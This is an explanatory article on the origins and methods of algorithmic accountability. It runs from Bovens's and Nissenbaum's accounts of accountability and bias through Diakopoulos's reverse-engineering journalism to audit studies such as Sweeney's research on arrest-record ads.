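# Algorithmic accountability: how the field was defined and how it assesses the power, bias and influence of automated systems

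## Before 2013: the ideas of accountability, bias and error that the field inherited

Algorithmic accountability is the study and practice of making people and organisations answer for what their automated systems do. The name came in the early 2010s from journalists investigating software whose owners kept its workings secret. Most of its concepts are older. Scholars of public administration had already worked out what accountability involves, philosophers had asked why computers make it harder to achieve, and statisticians had named the different ways a prediction can be wrong.

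An algorithm is a series of defined steps that turns an input into an output. A programmer may write the steps out, as in a rule that refuses credit to anyone whose debts exceed half their income. In machine learning, the programmer instead runs a procedure that fits a statistical model to past cases, and the fitted model supplies the rule. Both kinds of algorithm affect people mainly as part of an algorithmic system, which consists of software that ranks, classifies, links or filters, together with the data, people and rules around it.

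Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank bought its scoring software from a vendor, which fitted the model to ten years of the bank's lending records. A credit bureau supplies her payment history. The software returns a score of 540. The bank's managers have set the cut-off at 600, and a loan officer who cannot change the result tells her the bank has refused the loan. The algorithm is the formula that produced 540. The algorithmic system also includes the bureau's file, the managers' cut-off and the officer's lack of discretion, and any of these may be the reason she was refused.

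### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made property holders declare their possessions to the crown. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, retold that history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* in 2007. By then everyone favoured accountability, but few could say whether a given official was subject to it, so Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts.

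On that definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

In the loan case the obvious actor is the bank, though the vendor or the manager who chose the cut-off could also fill the role. If the applicant complains to a financial ombudsman, an official who examines customers' complaints, the ombudsman is the forum. An obligation links the two, because banking law requires the bank to reply. Bovens also counts informal obligations, and even self-imposed ones such as a voluntary audit. The bank must account for its conduct by giving the score, the cut-off and the records behind them, and then defending them. The ombudsman can ask why the cut-off is 600, or why a late payment from six years ago still counts, and then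 makes a judgement. There may also be consequences, such as the bank reopening the application or a newspaper reporting the ruling.

Bovens wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot fine anybody, yet they often obtain redress. He still required that some consequence be possible, since otherwise an actor is only providing information. Scholars disagree about what an actor should face consequences for. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (Poechhacker and Kacianka, 2021) sets out a rival definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which gives the forum a right to punish an actor that fails to inform it or to justify its decisions. Read strictly, Lindberg's definition would leave a bank that candidly defended a bad rule at little risk of punishment, whereas Bovens's definition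 also lets the forum judge the rule.

Different forums apply different tests to the same conduct, so one may accept what another condemns. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. If a bank refuses someone credit because of a score, a court will ask whether the refusal was lawful, a banking supervisor whether the scoring keeps the bank solvent, and a consumer group whether it is fair.

Bovens was writing about the European Union, and his concept of accountability fits private companies less well. A ministry answers to parliament, which answers to the voters. A bank or a search engine has no such line of accountability, so its obligation to explain has to come from a statute, a contract or the fear of bad publicity. Bovens doubted that interest groups and citizens' panels were full forums even for public agencies, since they often lacked any power to judge or sanction. That doubt applies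 even more to a company that owes those groups nothing.

### Transparency, responsibility and liability

If the bank published its entire scoring formula, it would be transparent but not accountable in Bovens's sense. Publication would give a forum information to use, but would not create that forum or oblige the bank to answer questions. Consulting customers before buying the software would be participation rather than accountability, because it comes before the conduct that needs explaining. Accountability is a form of control that works by making an actor justify its conduct. A law that fixed the cut-off would also control the bank, but without requiring it to justify itself.

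Responsibility is a broader and vaguer term than accountability. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates four senses of it, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose the credit bureau had filed a stranger's missed payments under the applicant's name.

- The clerk who merged the files bears causal responsibility. The mistake was a necessary element of a set of conditions (the false record, the formula, the cut-off) that together sufficed for the refusal.
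- The bank's data team bears role responsibility if checking incoming records is part of its job.
- Legal liability depends on the law. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.
- Moral responsibility requires that a person caused the outcome, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame requires, in addition, that the person fell short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care.

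On this scheme, causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability and for moral responsibility, so finding the clerk does not settle whom to blame or who should pay. Accountability in Bovens's sense can start before any of this is established. The ombudsman can summon the bank before anyone knows whose mistake it was, and the bank may turn out to have behaved well.

In practice, too, a firm can meet a liability without being held accountable. Under strict liability, it compensates victims without anyone proving fault. A bank can meet its liability by paying the applicant and having her sign a confidentiality clause, without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* records that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum urged readers to keep liability and accountability distinct, because liability centres on compensating the victim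 while accountability centres on what each person involved did.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that the spread of computers was eroding accountability. She started from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm when their action caused it and was faulty. She thought computers make both conditions hard to establish, and she named four barriers to accountability.

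The first is the problem of many hands. The person at fault, often a programmer, is seldom the person whose action directly causes the harm, often a user, and each works among dozens of others. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it massively overdosed six patients within two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software contained errors, the manufacturer tested it poorly and exaggerated its reliability, and the follow-up of accident reports was inadequate. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. A regulator can still respond without finding a culprit. The US Food and Drug Administration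 later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to *Therac-25*, a university teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped.

Bovens had found the same problem in government, where conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He listed four ways for a forum to proceed: it can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each member for his or her own contribution. He thought the last was the fairest. Courts and inspectors often prefer to pursue the organisation because they then don't have to work out who did what. This is less useful in the loan case, where the people involved work for three organisations: a bank, a vendor and a bureau.

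Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards. She argued that programming had no clear standard of negligence, so people expected bugs and excused them. If the bank's software read a blank in the "years at current address" field as zero and took 80 points off the score, the bank might apologise for a computer error, even though somebody chose to treat blanks as zeros and somebody else failed to test that choice.

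The third is blaming the computer. A loan officer can plausibly tell a customer "The computer turned you down", because the computer is the most immediate cause of the decision and now does work that a person used to answer for. The officer may in fact have had little say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a later revision that when public agencies automated student loans, benefits and fines, discretion moved from front-line officials to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. Citizens rarely meet these managers and experts.

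In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that artificial agents could be accountable without being responsible, as a dog is when people correct it, and that the remedy for a bad agent was to modify or delete it. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the humans who build and deploy such systems. Bovens's definition supports Johnson, because a deleted program has not justified anything to anybody, and whoever chose to run it still has questions to answer. Porter and colleagues likewise exclude AI systems from legal and moral responsibility.

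The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products but disclaimed responsibility for what they did, typically in a "shrink-wrap" licence inside the packaging. In the loan case, the vendor's contract might make the formula a trade secret and exclude all damages. The bank then cannot inspect the formula it bought, and the applicant, who signed nothing with the vendor, may have no claim against the vendor.

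### The barriers after machine learning

Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the four barriers a quarter of a century later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper concluded that all four remained and that machine learning had made them harder to overcome. More people are now involved, because one team frames the problem, another picks the data and a third trains the model, often starting from a general-purpose model that a large company trained for no particular use. If the result harms someone, the company can blame the user for misusing the model, and the user can blame the company for not providing instructions.

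Their revision of the "bugs" barrier is the most useful part. Misclassification is a normal property of a statistical model, so errors can occur even when the code has no mistakes. If a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy misses one, its developers can call the miss an unavoidable error. If the patient objects, they can reply that the model is performing as promised, which shifts the blame to the computer or to mathematics. Both replies leave out the people who decided that 94 per cent was good enough. Developers can also blame chance, because changing the order in which a tumour-detection model receives its training examples can alter its performance by a surprising amount. As for ownership, vendors invoke trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and makers of semi-automated products blame the human user.

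Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies build and sell software, not to software itself. They recommend standards of care and audits at each stage of development, strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, and lasting institutions with the power to make the parties answer for what they do. As evidence that the barriers can be overcome, they point to computer scientists who worked to correct discrimination by their models when they might have dismissed it as another bug. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because researchers raising their own expectations falls well short of a company having to answer to a forum. Strict liability also has a drawback that follows from Nissenbaum's own distinction, since a firm can treat the payments as a cost of business and never explain itself.

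A model may make more errors for one group than for another but harm only some of the first group's members. It is then unclear whether the developer owes an account to everyone it exposed to the higher risk or only to those it injured. This question recurs throughout the field. To debate it, a forum needs a way to describe bias and count errors.

### Kinds of bias, and the basic rates

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places this classification among the foundations of research on algorithmic bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices. For example, if a bank's loan officers spent ten years turning down sound applicants from one district, a model fitted to their decisions will reproduce that pattern. Technical bias arises from technical constraints, such as an application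 form with room for only one employer, which understates the income of anyone with two part-time jobs. Emergent bias appears in the context of use, as when a bank applies a model that worked well for salaried townspeople to seasonal farm workers.

The division helps a forum decide whom to question. The forum can fairly ask the vendor about the form, but the move to the countryside was the bank's decision, and the vendor may have had no say in it.

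A bank can't count all of its lending software's errors, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose, as a trial, it lends to all 200 applicants from two districts, notes whom the software would have flagged as likely to default (fail to repay), and waits two years.

| District | Applicants | Defaulted, flagged | Defaulted, not flagged | Repaid, flagged | Repaid, not flagged |
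|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 100 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 72 |
| Harbour | 100 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here the outcome is default, and the base rate is 20 per cent in Hill and 40 per cent in Harbour.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision. If the bank approved everyone the software did not flag, it would approve 77 per cent of Hill's applicants and 64 per cent of Harbour's. Researchers had long compared such rates in studies that sent matched applicants to employers and landlords to detect discrimination.

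The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags as having it. The software flagged 8 of the 80 people who repaid in Hill and 6 of the 60 who repaid in Harbour, a rate of 10 per cent in each. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. The software missed 5 of the 20 defaulters in Hill and 10 of the 40 in Harbour, a rate of 25 per cent in each.

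The software thus makes errors at identical rates in the two districts and still approves far fewer people in one of them. The arithmetic behind the gap is short:

approval rate = (base rate × false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

For Hill this gives 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77, and for Harbour 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64. Because the error rates are equal, the whole difference comes from the base rates. That would fully defend the bank only if the base rates were beyond question, and they may not be. If the bank had charged Harbour's borrowers higher interest, more of them would have defaulted as a result, and the 40 per cent default rate would partly measure the bank's own conduct.

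## 2013 to 2016: journalism defines algorithmic accountability as the study of power

Repeating the arithmetic for Hill and Harbour requires a complete set of lending records. Reporters in the early 2010s who wanted to investigate the software used by search engines, online shops and election campaigns had no comparable records, and the owners mostly would not say how it worked. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher in computational journalism (the use of programming and data analysis in reporting), recalled in *The Algorithms Beat* that he coined the term "algorithmic accountability" for this work in an August 2013 article for Slate, *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms*. He then wrote a longer report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and the Columbia Journalism Review republished it as *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). His 2015 academic version, also called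 *Algorithmic Accountability*, described the purpose of such reporting as bringing out the "power structures, biases, and influences that computational artifacts exercise in society".

That aim is wider than counting errors, because software can work as intended and still give its owner a great deal of power. The Tow report opens with websites that published police mug shots, some of which charged people to take them down. Oregon, Georgia and Utah passed laws requiring such sites to remove the photos once a person's record was clear. Google simply changed its ranking so that the sites appeared lower in its results. Diakopoulos objected to the public's lack of a clear view of how companies used this kind of power, not to the outcome.

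He located the power in decisions that software makes by itself or influences by steering the person who decides. An official given a ranked list of cases is free to ignore the ranking, but it still affects which cases she looks at. People choose an algorithm's criteria, training data and definitions, so he wanted investigators to treat every algorithm as a human creation and ask what its creators intended.

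In Bovens's terms, a newspaper is a fairly weak forum because companies do not have to answer its questions. Diakopoulos expected pressure on companies to come from the public and from other forums that took up reporters' findings.

### Four decisions

Prioritisation ranks things so that some get attention at the expense of others. New York City, for example, used software to rank buildings for fire inspection. Diakopoulos reported in 2014 that 70 per cent of inspections with the software led to orders to leave unsafe dwellings, compared with 13 per cent without it. These figures cover only the buildings that inspectors visited, so they do not show how many dangerous buildings the software ranked too low for anyone to visit.

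Journalists investigating a ranking ask which criteria it uses, how much each one counts and whether the basis is fair. New York's education department had ranked about 15 per cent of its teachers by a "value-added" score, meant to isolate each teacher's contribution to pupils' progress. News organisations obtained the scores through a records request. The correlation between a teacher's scores with different pupils or classes was only 24 per cent. If that is an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.24, a teacher's score with one class accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores with another. Outsiders could see that the scores were noisy but could not work out why without knowing the criteria.

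Classification puts a case into a category. YouTube's Content ID, for example, scans uploaded videos for copyrighted music. It can flag a lawful video (a false positive) or miss an infringing one (a false negative), and adjusting its threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. Music companies and uploaders will want different thresholds, so choosing one is a value judgement. Investigators therefore ask who chose the threshold and whom it favours. They also ask who labelled the training examples, since the software learns those people's definitions.

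Association links one thing to another. An IBM white paper described software that connected a would-be foster parent, through a shared address and phone number, to a brother with a criminal conviction. The paper said that approving him was "not recommended". The link in this example is correct, and the harm comes from what a social worker would infer from it. An investigator has to ask how alike two records must be before the software links them, and what people who see the link will conclude.

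Filtering includes or excludes information. The Chinese social network Weibo scanned posts for objectionable content before publication and passed doubtful ones to a human censor. The questions about a filter are what it leaves out or over-emphasises, whose editorial rules it follows, and whether those rules are justified.

Most systems combine these decisions. Content ID classifies a video and may then filter it out, and a search engine associates pages with a query before ranking them. The scheme helps investigators come up with good questions, but it does not measure how much power a decision has. That depends on how many people it affects and how much it harms them, which investigators have to find out separately.

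### Why disclosure falls short

Diakopoulos favoured more disclosure but thought it would often fail. Companies protect their methods as trade secrets, and the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold a vendor's trade secrets too. Publishing a ranking formula also helps people game it, so a search engine that revealed its criteria might get more spam. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Even honest disclosure takes effort to understand. Restaurant inspection scores had worked well as public information, but an algorithm is much harder to explain in a form that people can use.

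A legal duty to disclose did not solve the problem either. A 2007 law required US agencies to report on their data mining. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2012 that it had done no data mining, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked contained a conflicting account of data mining at the National Security Agency.

Diakopoulos later qualified the point about gaming. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2016), published in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he noted that nobody can game a criterion they have no control over. Some gaming is even welcome. If people knew what raised a credit score, they might raise theirs by managing their money responsibly.

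### Working from inputs and outputs

His alternative was reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves by examining it from outside. Even if the owner hides the code, an investigator can vary the inputs, record the outputs and build a theory of what happens in between. This can also expose side effects that the designers do not know about.

Diakopoulos distinguished two situations. In the first, called black-box access, an investigator can see both inputs and outputs. In the second, only the outputs are visible, as with the New York teachers' scores, and reporters must use interviews and documents to learn what the inputs were. He thought data journalists met the second situation most often.

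He divided an investigation into choosing a target, sampling it and finding the story. His own study of autocomplete, the feature that suggests endings for a half-typed search, followed these steps. Google and Microsoft's Bing were good targets because both companies had said publicly that they filtered out pornographic or offensive suggestions, a claim he could test. For his sample, he automatically sent both search engines 110 sex-related words from academic and slang sources and noted which produced no suggestions, a likely sign of blocking. He then put "child" in front of each word. He also combined 348 violent verbs with "how to" and "how can I". He looked for the story by filtering some 14,000 results on violence for those that mentioned people or animals, which left fewer than 1,000 to read.

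Some of the "child" queries produced suggestions related to child pornography, which both companies meant to exclude. Bing offered no suggestions for "homosexual", and Microsoft told him that seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content. Counting blocked words alone would have misled him, because Google blocked more words outright, while Bing often removed only the offending suggestions or treated the word as a misspelling of something innocent. He also discarded suggestions that the companies' programming interfaces returned but their search pages never displayed.

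Google (2016) later said that, after complaints, it had changed autocomplete to avoid disparaging completions of people's names. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reported that the problem persisted after the change. In *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) still considered it an open question who should have the authority to decide what autocomplete suppresses.

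The difference between what a programming interface returns and what a user sees nearly spoiled another of his five cases. Michael Keller, a reporter, wanted to know which misspelled words an iPhone would not correct. He began with Apple's programming interface, then noticed that the phone corrected some words that the interface did not. He switched to software that imitates a new iPhone and scripted it to type and click as a person would. For The Daily Beast's *The Apple 'Kill List'* (2013), he tried two misspellings of each of roughly 250,000 words, then twelve more for each of the about 20,000 that looked suspicious. The simulated iPhone never suggested the correct spelling for more than 14,000 words.

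Most of these words were technical or rare, but they included "abortion", "rape" and "ammo". Limited storage was a poor explanation, since the phone corrected "lymphadenopathy". Apple declined to comment, so Keller could not confirm the reason for the pattern. Diakopoulos classified the case as autocorrection, although Keller had explicitly tested the menu of spelling suggestions rather than autocorrect.

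In 2012, reporters at the Wall Street Journal investigated whether online shops charged different people different prices. They had to create their own inputs, so they visited sites through rented servers in different places and built artificial customers with different browsing histories. They first looked for items whose price varied by location, then wrote separate code to study each site that stood out. At Staples, an office-supplies chain, distance from a rival's store explained about 90 per cent of the pricing pattern.

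Two difficulties recur in later work with simulated users. The rented servers were often outside residential postcodes, so the sample did not quite match real shoppers. Shops also run experiments that show different pages to visitors at random, and an outsider can mistake the differences for a pattern or for noise. Diakopoulos advised sending all the inputs at the same time if a system seemed likely to change.

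### The executives' trading plans

The Journal's other investigation involved algorithms only in a loose sense. US executives may sell their company's shares under a plan that sets the rules in advance, such as a date or a price, so long as they do not base it on inside information. Reporters suspected that some executives used these plans as a cover for well-timed trades. *Bronze* (2013), an account of the series written when it won a business-journalism prize, explains the method. The reporters extracted about 2.5 million trades from regulatory filings and matched them with 824,764 company announcements. Of the 20,237 executives who traded in the week before news, 1,418 benefited from an average price move of more than 10 per cent, having bought before a rise or sold before a fall. Only 786 lost out from a move that large.

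To pick out individuals, the reporters used a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities through repeated random trials. A program placed each executive's trades at random times in the stock's history and counted how often these random trades did at least as well as the real ones. If the random trades almost never did as well, the executive had been either very lucky or well informed.

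This is risky as evidence against any one person. If all 20,237 executives had traded at random, about 20 would still have had results that only one random trial in a thousand could match. Fortune's *How to really stop some insider trading* (2012) called the study flawed and "the data equivalent of entrapment", while accepting that too many executives seemed to trade on what they knew. Comparisons between groups are less affected by chance. Among executives who reported trading under a plan in the week before news, one in 33 of those who traded at irregular intervals made gains, or avoided losses, of more than 20 per cent, compared with one in 117 of those who traded at the same time each year.

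The inputs in this case were only partly visible, though Diakopoulos counted them as visible because the timing of every trade was public. The plans were secret, and some may have responded to inputs such as a competitor's share price, so the reporters could test only the inputs they thought of. Later, with more information available, the Journal analysed 75,000 prearranged sales, according to *Rule 10b5-1* (2022), a note for corporate lawyers. It found that about a fifth took place within 60 trading days of the executive adopting the plan, and that these sales came before a fall in the share price more often than sales made after that period.

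### ProPublica's mistake about age

During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama's team sent slightly different versions of the same email to different supporters. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, wanted to know who got which version, but the campaign would not say. More than 600 readers forwarded over 30,000 political emails to ProPublica and answered a survey about characteristics such as their age, sex and income. The emails were the outputs, but ProPublica had no access to the inputs in the campaign's databases, so it used the survey answers as a substitute.

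ProPublica's software, the Message Machine, gave each word in an email a high weight if it was frequent in that email but rare in the whole collection. It then compared the emails' weighted words to group the versions of a single mailing. For each version it built a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that predicts who will receive it. One published tree split recipients first by how much money the campaign had previously requested from them and then, in one branch, by whether they were under 44.

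To test a tree, the Machine held back one email from each version and checked whether the tree assigned it correctly. The measure was the F score, which combines precision (the share of the tree's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that it finds):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ProPublica treated a tree as accurate if it scored above 0.90. On this basis, its *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers* stated that the Obama campaign had used age to target an email of 29 May with the subject line "Good Morning". Nieman Lab's *ProPublica's Message Machine is figuring out what the Obama campaign knows* (2012) reported the broader claim that age mattered to the campaign.

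The claim about the email was wrong, and there are two accounts of why. Scott Klein, an editor on the project, told Diakopoulos that the campaign had been using donation history, which was correlated with age. For example, if 40 of 50 older readers and 10 of 50 younger ones have donated before, and the campaign sends version A to past donors and version B to everyone else, version A reaches 80 per cent of the older readers and 20 per cent of the younger ones, although nobody at the campaign has looked at age. Comparing older and younger people within the donor group would reveal this, but the reporters had to infer from the wording of the emails who had donated. They already knew about this kind of problem, since Jeff Larson of ProPublica had told Nieman Lab that he could not separate the effect of income from that of past donations.

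ProPublica's correction of 3 January 2013 gives a different explanation. Amelia Showalter, who had run the campaign's digital analytics, said that the email went to random segments of the list and that the campaign had "virtually never" targeted fundraising emails by age. If so, donation history did not explain the pattern either, and the software had found a pattern in random assignments. This can easily happen with such a small test. If a mailing has three versions and the test uses three held-back emails, random guessing gets all three right once in 27 tries on average. Across 270 such mailings, about ten decision trees with no predictive value would get a perfect score.

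The correction is better evidence about that email than Klein's recollection, because it identifies the message and comes from the person in charge of the analysis. If Klein was right, ProPublica was wrong about the cause but right that older and younger readers tended to get different emails. But if Showalter was right, even that difference was a coincidence of who had signed up.

An experiment could have separated these possibilities by changing only a recipient's age, but ProPublica's recipients were real people whom it could only observe. Diakopoulos therefore preferred experiments where they were possible, though he did not think they could establish intent. Klein had dropped an idea for using a computer to detect gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts for partisan advantage) because, he said, it "is a motive, not a shape". To establish a motive, reporters still needed documents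 and people willing to talk.

### What organisations should disclose

The Tow report ended with a tentative list of things to make public: ranking criteria, inputs, error rates and the reasons for the balance between them, training data, and the definitions behind similarity and classification. After a workshop in 2015 with about 50 people from the news media and universities, Diakopoulos reorganised and extended it. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* proposes five categories:

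- Human involvement: the purpose of the algorithm, who controls it and who answers for it.
- Data: its quality, where it came from, how people labelled and edited it, and what it leaves out.
- The model: which inputs it uses, their weights, and the assumptions behind them.
- Inferencing: the margin of error, the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and what the organisation does about known errors.
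- Algorithmic presence: whether an algorithm is in use at all, and what it has hidden from the user.

The call to name the people in charge is the most important addition, because a forum can only question an actor it can identify. The list omits full source code, which Diakopoulos thought excessive to disclose in most cases. He pointed out that carmakers publish crash-test results without publishing their engineering. He did not expect companies to volunteer damaging information, and suggested that regulators compel disclosure or at least require routine audits of important decisions such as credit scoring.

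He proposed a Freedom of Information Processing Act for government. Existing law gave access only to existing documents, so nobody could request an estimate of a person's race that an agency's software had calculated and used but never stored. Under the act, anyone could submit test data, and the agency would have to run it and return the results. A reporter could submit two records that differed only in race to see whether race changed the outcome. This would have given reporters the controlled inputs that ProPublica lacked, without exposing any code.

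### Reporting on algorithms since 2016

ProPublica's 2016 study of criminal risk scores made this kind of reporting famous. Diakopoulos later advised concentrating on outcomes and leaving the exact mechanism to others. His own work on the taxi app Uber shows why. He and a colleague found that people in Washington, DC waited longer for a car in areas where more residents were people of colour, even after allowing for income, poverty and population density. He could not show that Uber's software caused the disparity, because drivers also choose where to go, but the disparity existed whatever its cause.

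Few newsrooms took up reverse engineering. In AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, written around 2023 for a German journalists' magazine, the data journalism professor Christina Elmer said that reporters soon had to abandon it. Feeds such as TikTok's are so personal that two users hardly see the same system, and a sound study costs more than most editors will pay. Some reporters instead gained white-box access, which let them inspect the system itself. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, for example, obtained the model that Rotterdam used to flag possible welfare fraud, together with its training data and manuals. Such access hardly figured in the Tow report's cases.

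Elmer's verdict on reverse engineering now looks too strong. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable* records recommendations from about 100 journalists and other specialists who met in November 2025 to compare methods. They advised reporters to request contracts, impact assessments and user manuals before asking for code. If a company refuses everything, reporters can still study its outputs or ask users to export and share their own data. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide* (2026), produced with the same network, includes a case similar to those Diakopoulos studied. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected thousands of fare quotes from Grab, a ride-hailing app, and found that Grab was always adding a surge fee meant only for hours of heavy traffic. Grab replied that it had cooperated fully with the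 transport regulator's inquiry and taken part in its hearings.

Some reporters now doubt that finding faults in products is the right goal. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's image-recognition software mistook a device in a Black man's hand for a weapon but did not make the same mistake with a white person. He has stopped doing such tests because he considers them free quality control for the companies. The GIJN guide accordingly broadens the reporting to include the people who label a model's data, the data centres that run it and the agencies that use it. One of its examples is an asylum seeker who spent six months in US detention because officials relied on an app that mistranslated him.

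## From 2014: testing an algorithm from outside

In 2014 Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and three colleagues from the University of Illinois proposed testing software with audit studies, which social scientists had used on landlords and employers for decades. An audit study changes one detail about a person and checks whether that person is treated differently. ProPublica could not do this with the Obama campaign, for example by changing one supporter's age to see whether the campaign then sent her a different email.

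### Matched applicants

In an audit study, people who differ in only one relevant respect go through a real decision process, and researchers compare the results. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an American example from the early 1970s. Pairs of observers visited 25 apartment buildings, posing as couples looking for a flat and telling the same story at each one. White couples were told 80 per cent of the time that a flat was available, compared with less than half the time for couples from an ethnic minority.

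But two actors always differ in more than race, and researchers who expect prejudice may subtly help to produce it. Many researchers therefore switched to written applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and signalled race only through the applicant's name. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) reports that white names received 50 per cent more callbacks. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) says Black applicants were about 50 per cent less likely to get a callback. That is a bigger gap, because if white names get 15 callbacks for every 10 that Black names get, Black names get a third fewer.

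Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, expected the method to change when researchers applied it to software. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, which may handle nearly all of a country's searches and will probably resist the audit. They also thought auditors should not assume that a ranking serves its users. American Airlines had favoured its own flights in SABRE, the booking system it ran for travel agents, and its president told Congress that the airline had built the system for that purpose. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to give their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

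### Five designs

Suppose a researcher suspects that men see a jobs site's advertisement for a well-paid post more often than women do. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to investigate.

In a code audit, a researcher obtains a site's program and reads it. She may learn which data the program uses, but she can seldom tell from the code alone how it will treat millions of people whose data she does not have. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had suggested showing secret code only to trusted experts. This would keep the code from spammers but would not make it easier to interpret. Researchers have since audited code that X released.

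She could instead survey the site's users, asking men and women which advertisements they saw or collecting their screenshots. ProPublica's collection of forwarded campaign emails was roughly this kind of study. A survey like this records what real people received, and the company has little to object to. But people misremember, and men and women may visit different pages, so a difference in what they saw does not prove that the site used gender. People are also reluctant to share their health or financial records.

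A scraping audit uses a program to send many requests to a site and save the answers. A journalist at The Atlantic did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres, among them "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". Scraping works well for finding out what a site contains or how it ranks things for an anonymous visitor. Our researcher could not use scraping alone to find out who sees the job advertisement, because her program is not posing as a man or a woman.

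In a sock-puppet audit, a computer program poses as users of a site. To test for gender bias, for example, it creates accounts that differ only in stated gender, makes them behave identically and records what each receives. Because the researcher assigned the genders, she can attribute a reliable difference to them. She can also study traits that volunteers may not want to disclose, such as poverty or HIV status. However, she is giving the site false information, probably against its rules, and the site may recognise her accounts as fake.

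The last design replaces the puppets with recruited users, who are volunteers or people paid through a crowdsourcing service. They carry out set tasks and send back the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising option, largely because US law seemed to forbid using a program to impersonate a user but to allow hiring people to do the same tasks. Recruited users cost more, though, and those who use their own accounts bring their browsing histories to the test.

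### Names and arrest records

A Google search for Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, brought up an advertisement that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. It had arrest records for two women named Kristen, but its advertisements didn't appear in searches for their names.

To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney compiled 63 first names. Most came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and from a study of Californian birth records, which identified names that parents of one race gave far more often than parents of the other. The advertisements appeared only when a search matched an exact first and last name, so she needed the full names of real people. She found them through searches such as "Ebony PhD" and through a site that indexes online profiles. Where she could find photographs,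 88 per cent of the people with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96 per cent of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white.

In September and October 2012 she searched for 2,184 full names, once on google.com and once on reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared her browser's stored data before every search so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

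| Site | First name | Instant Checkmate advertisements | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 60% |
| reuters.com | white-identifying | 638 | 48% |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 92% |
| google.com | white-identifying | 66 | 80% |

On reuters.com, an advertisement for a Black-identifying name was thus 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. Sweeney also applied a test that US regulators use in employment cases, where they are concerned if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is below 80 per cent of another's. Neutral advertisements made up 40 per cent of the total for Black-identifying names and 52 per cent for white-identifying ones, a ratio of 77 per cent. Some names went against the pattern. Dustin, a name mostly given to white babies, drew arrest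 advertisements in 81 per cent of searches on one site and in all of them on the other.

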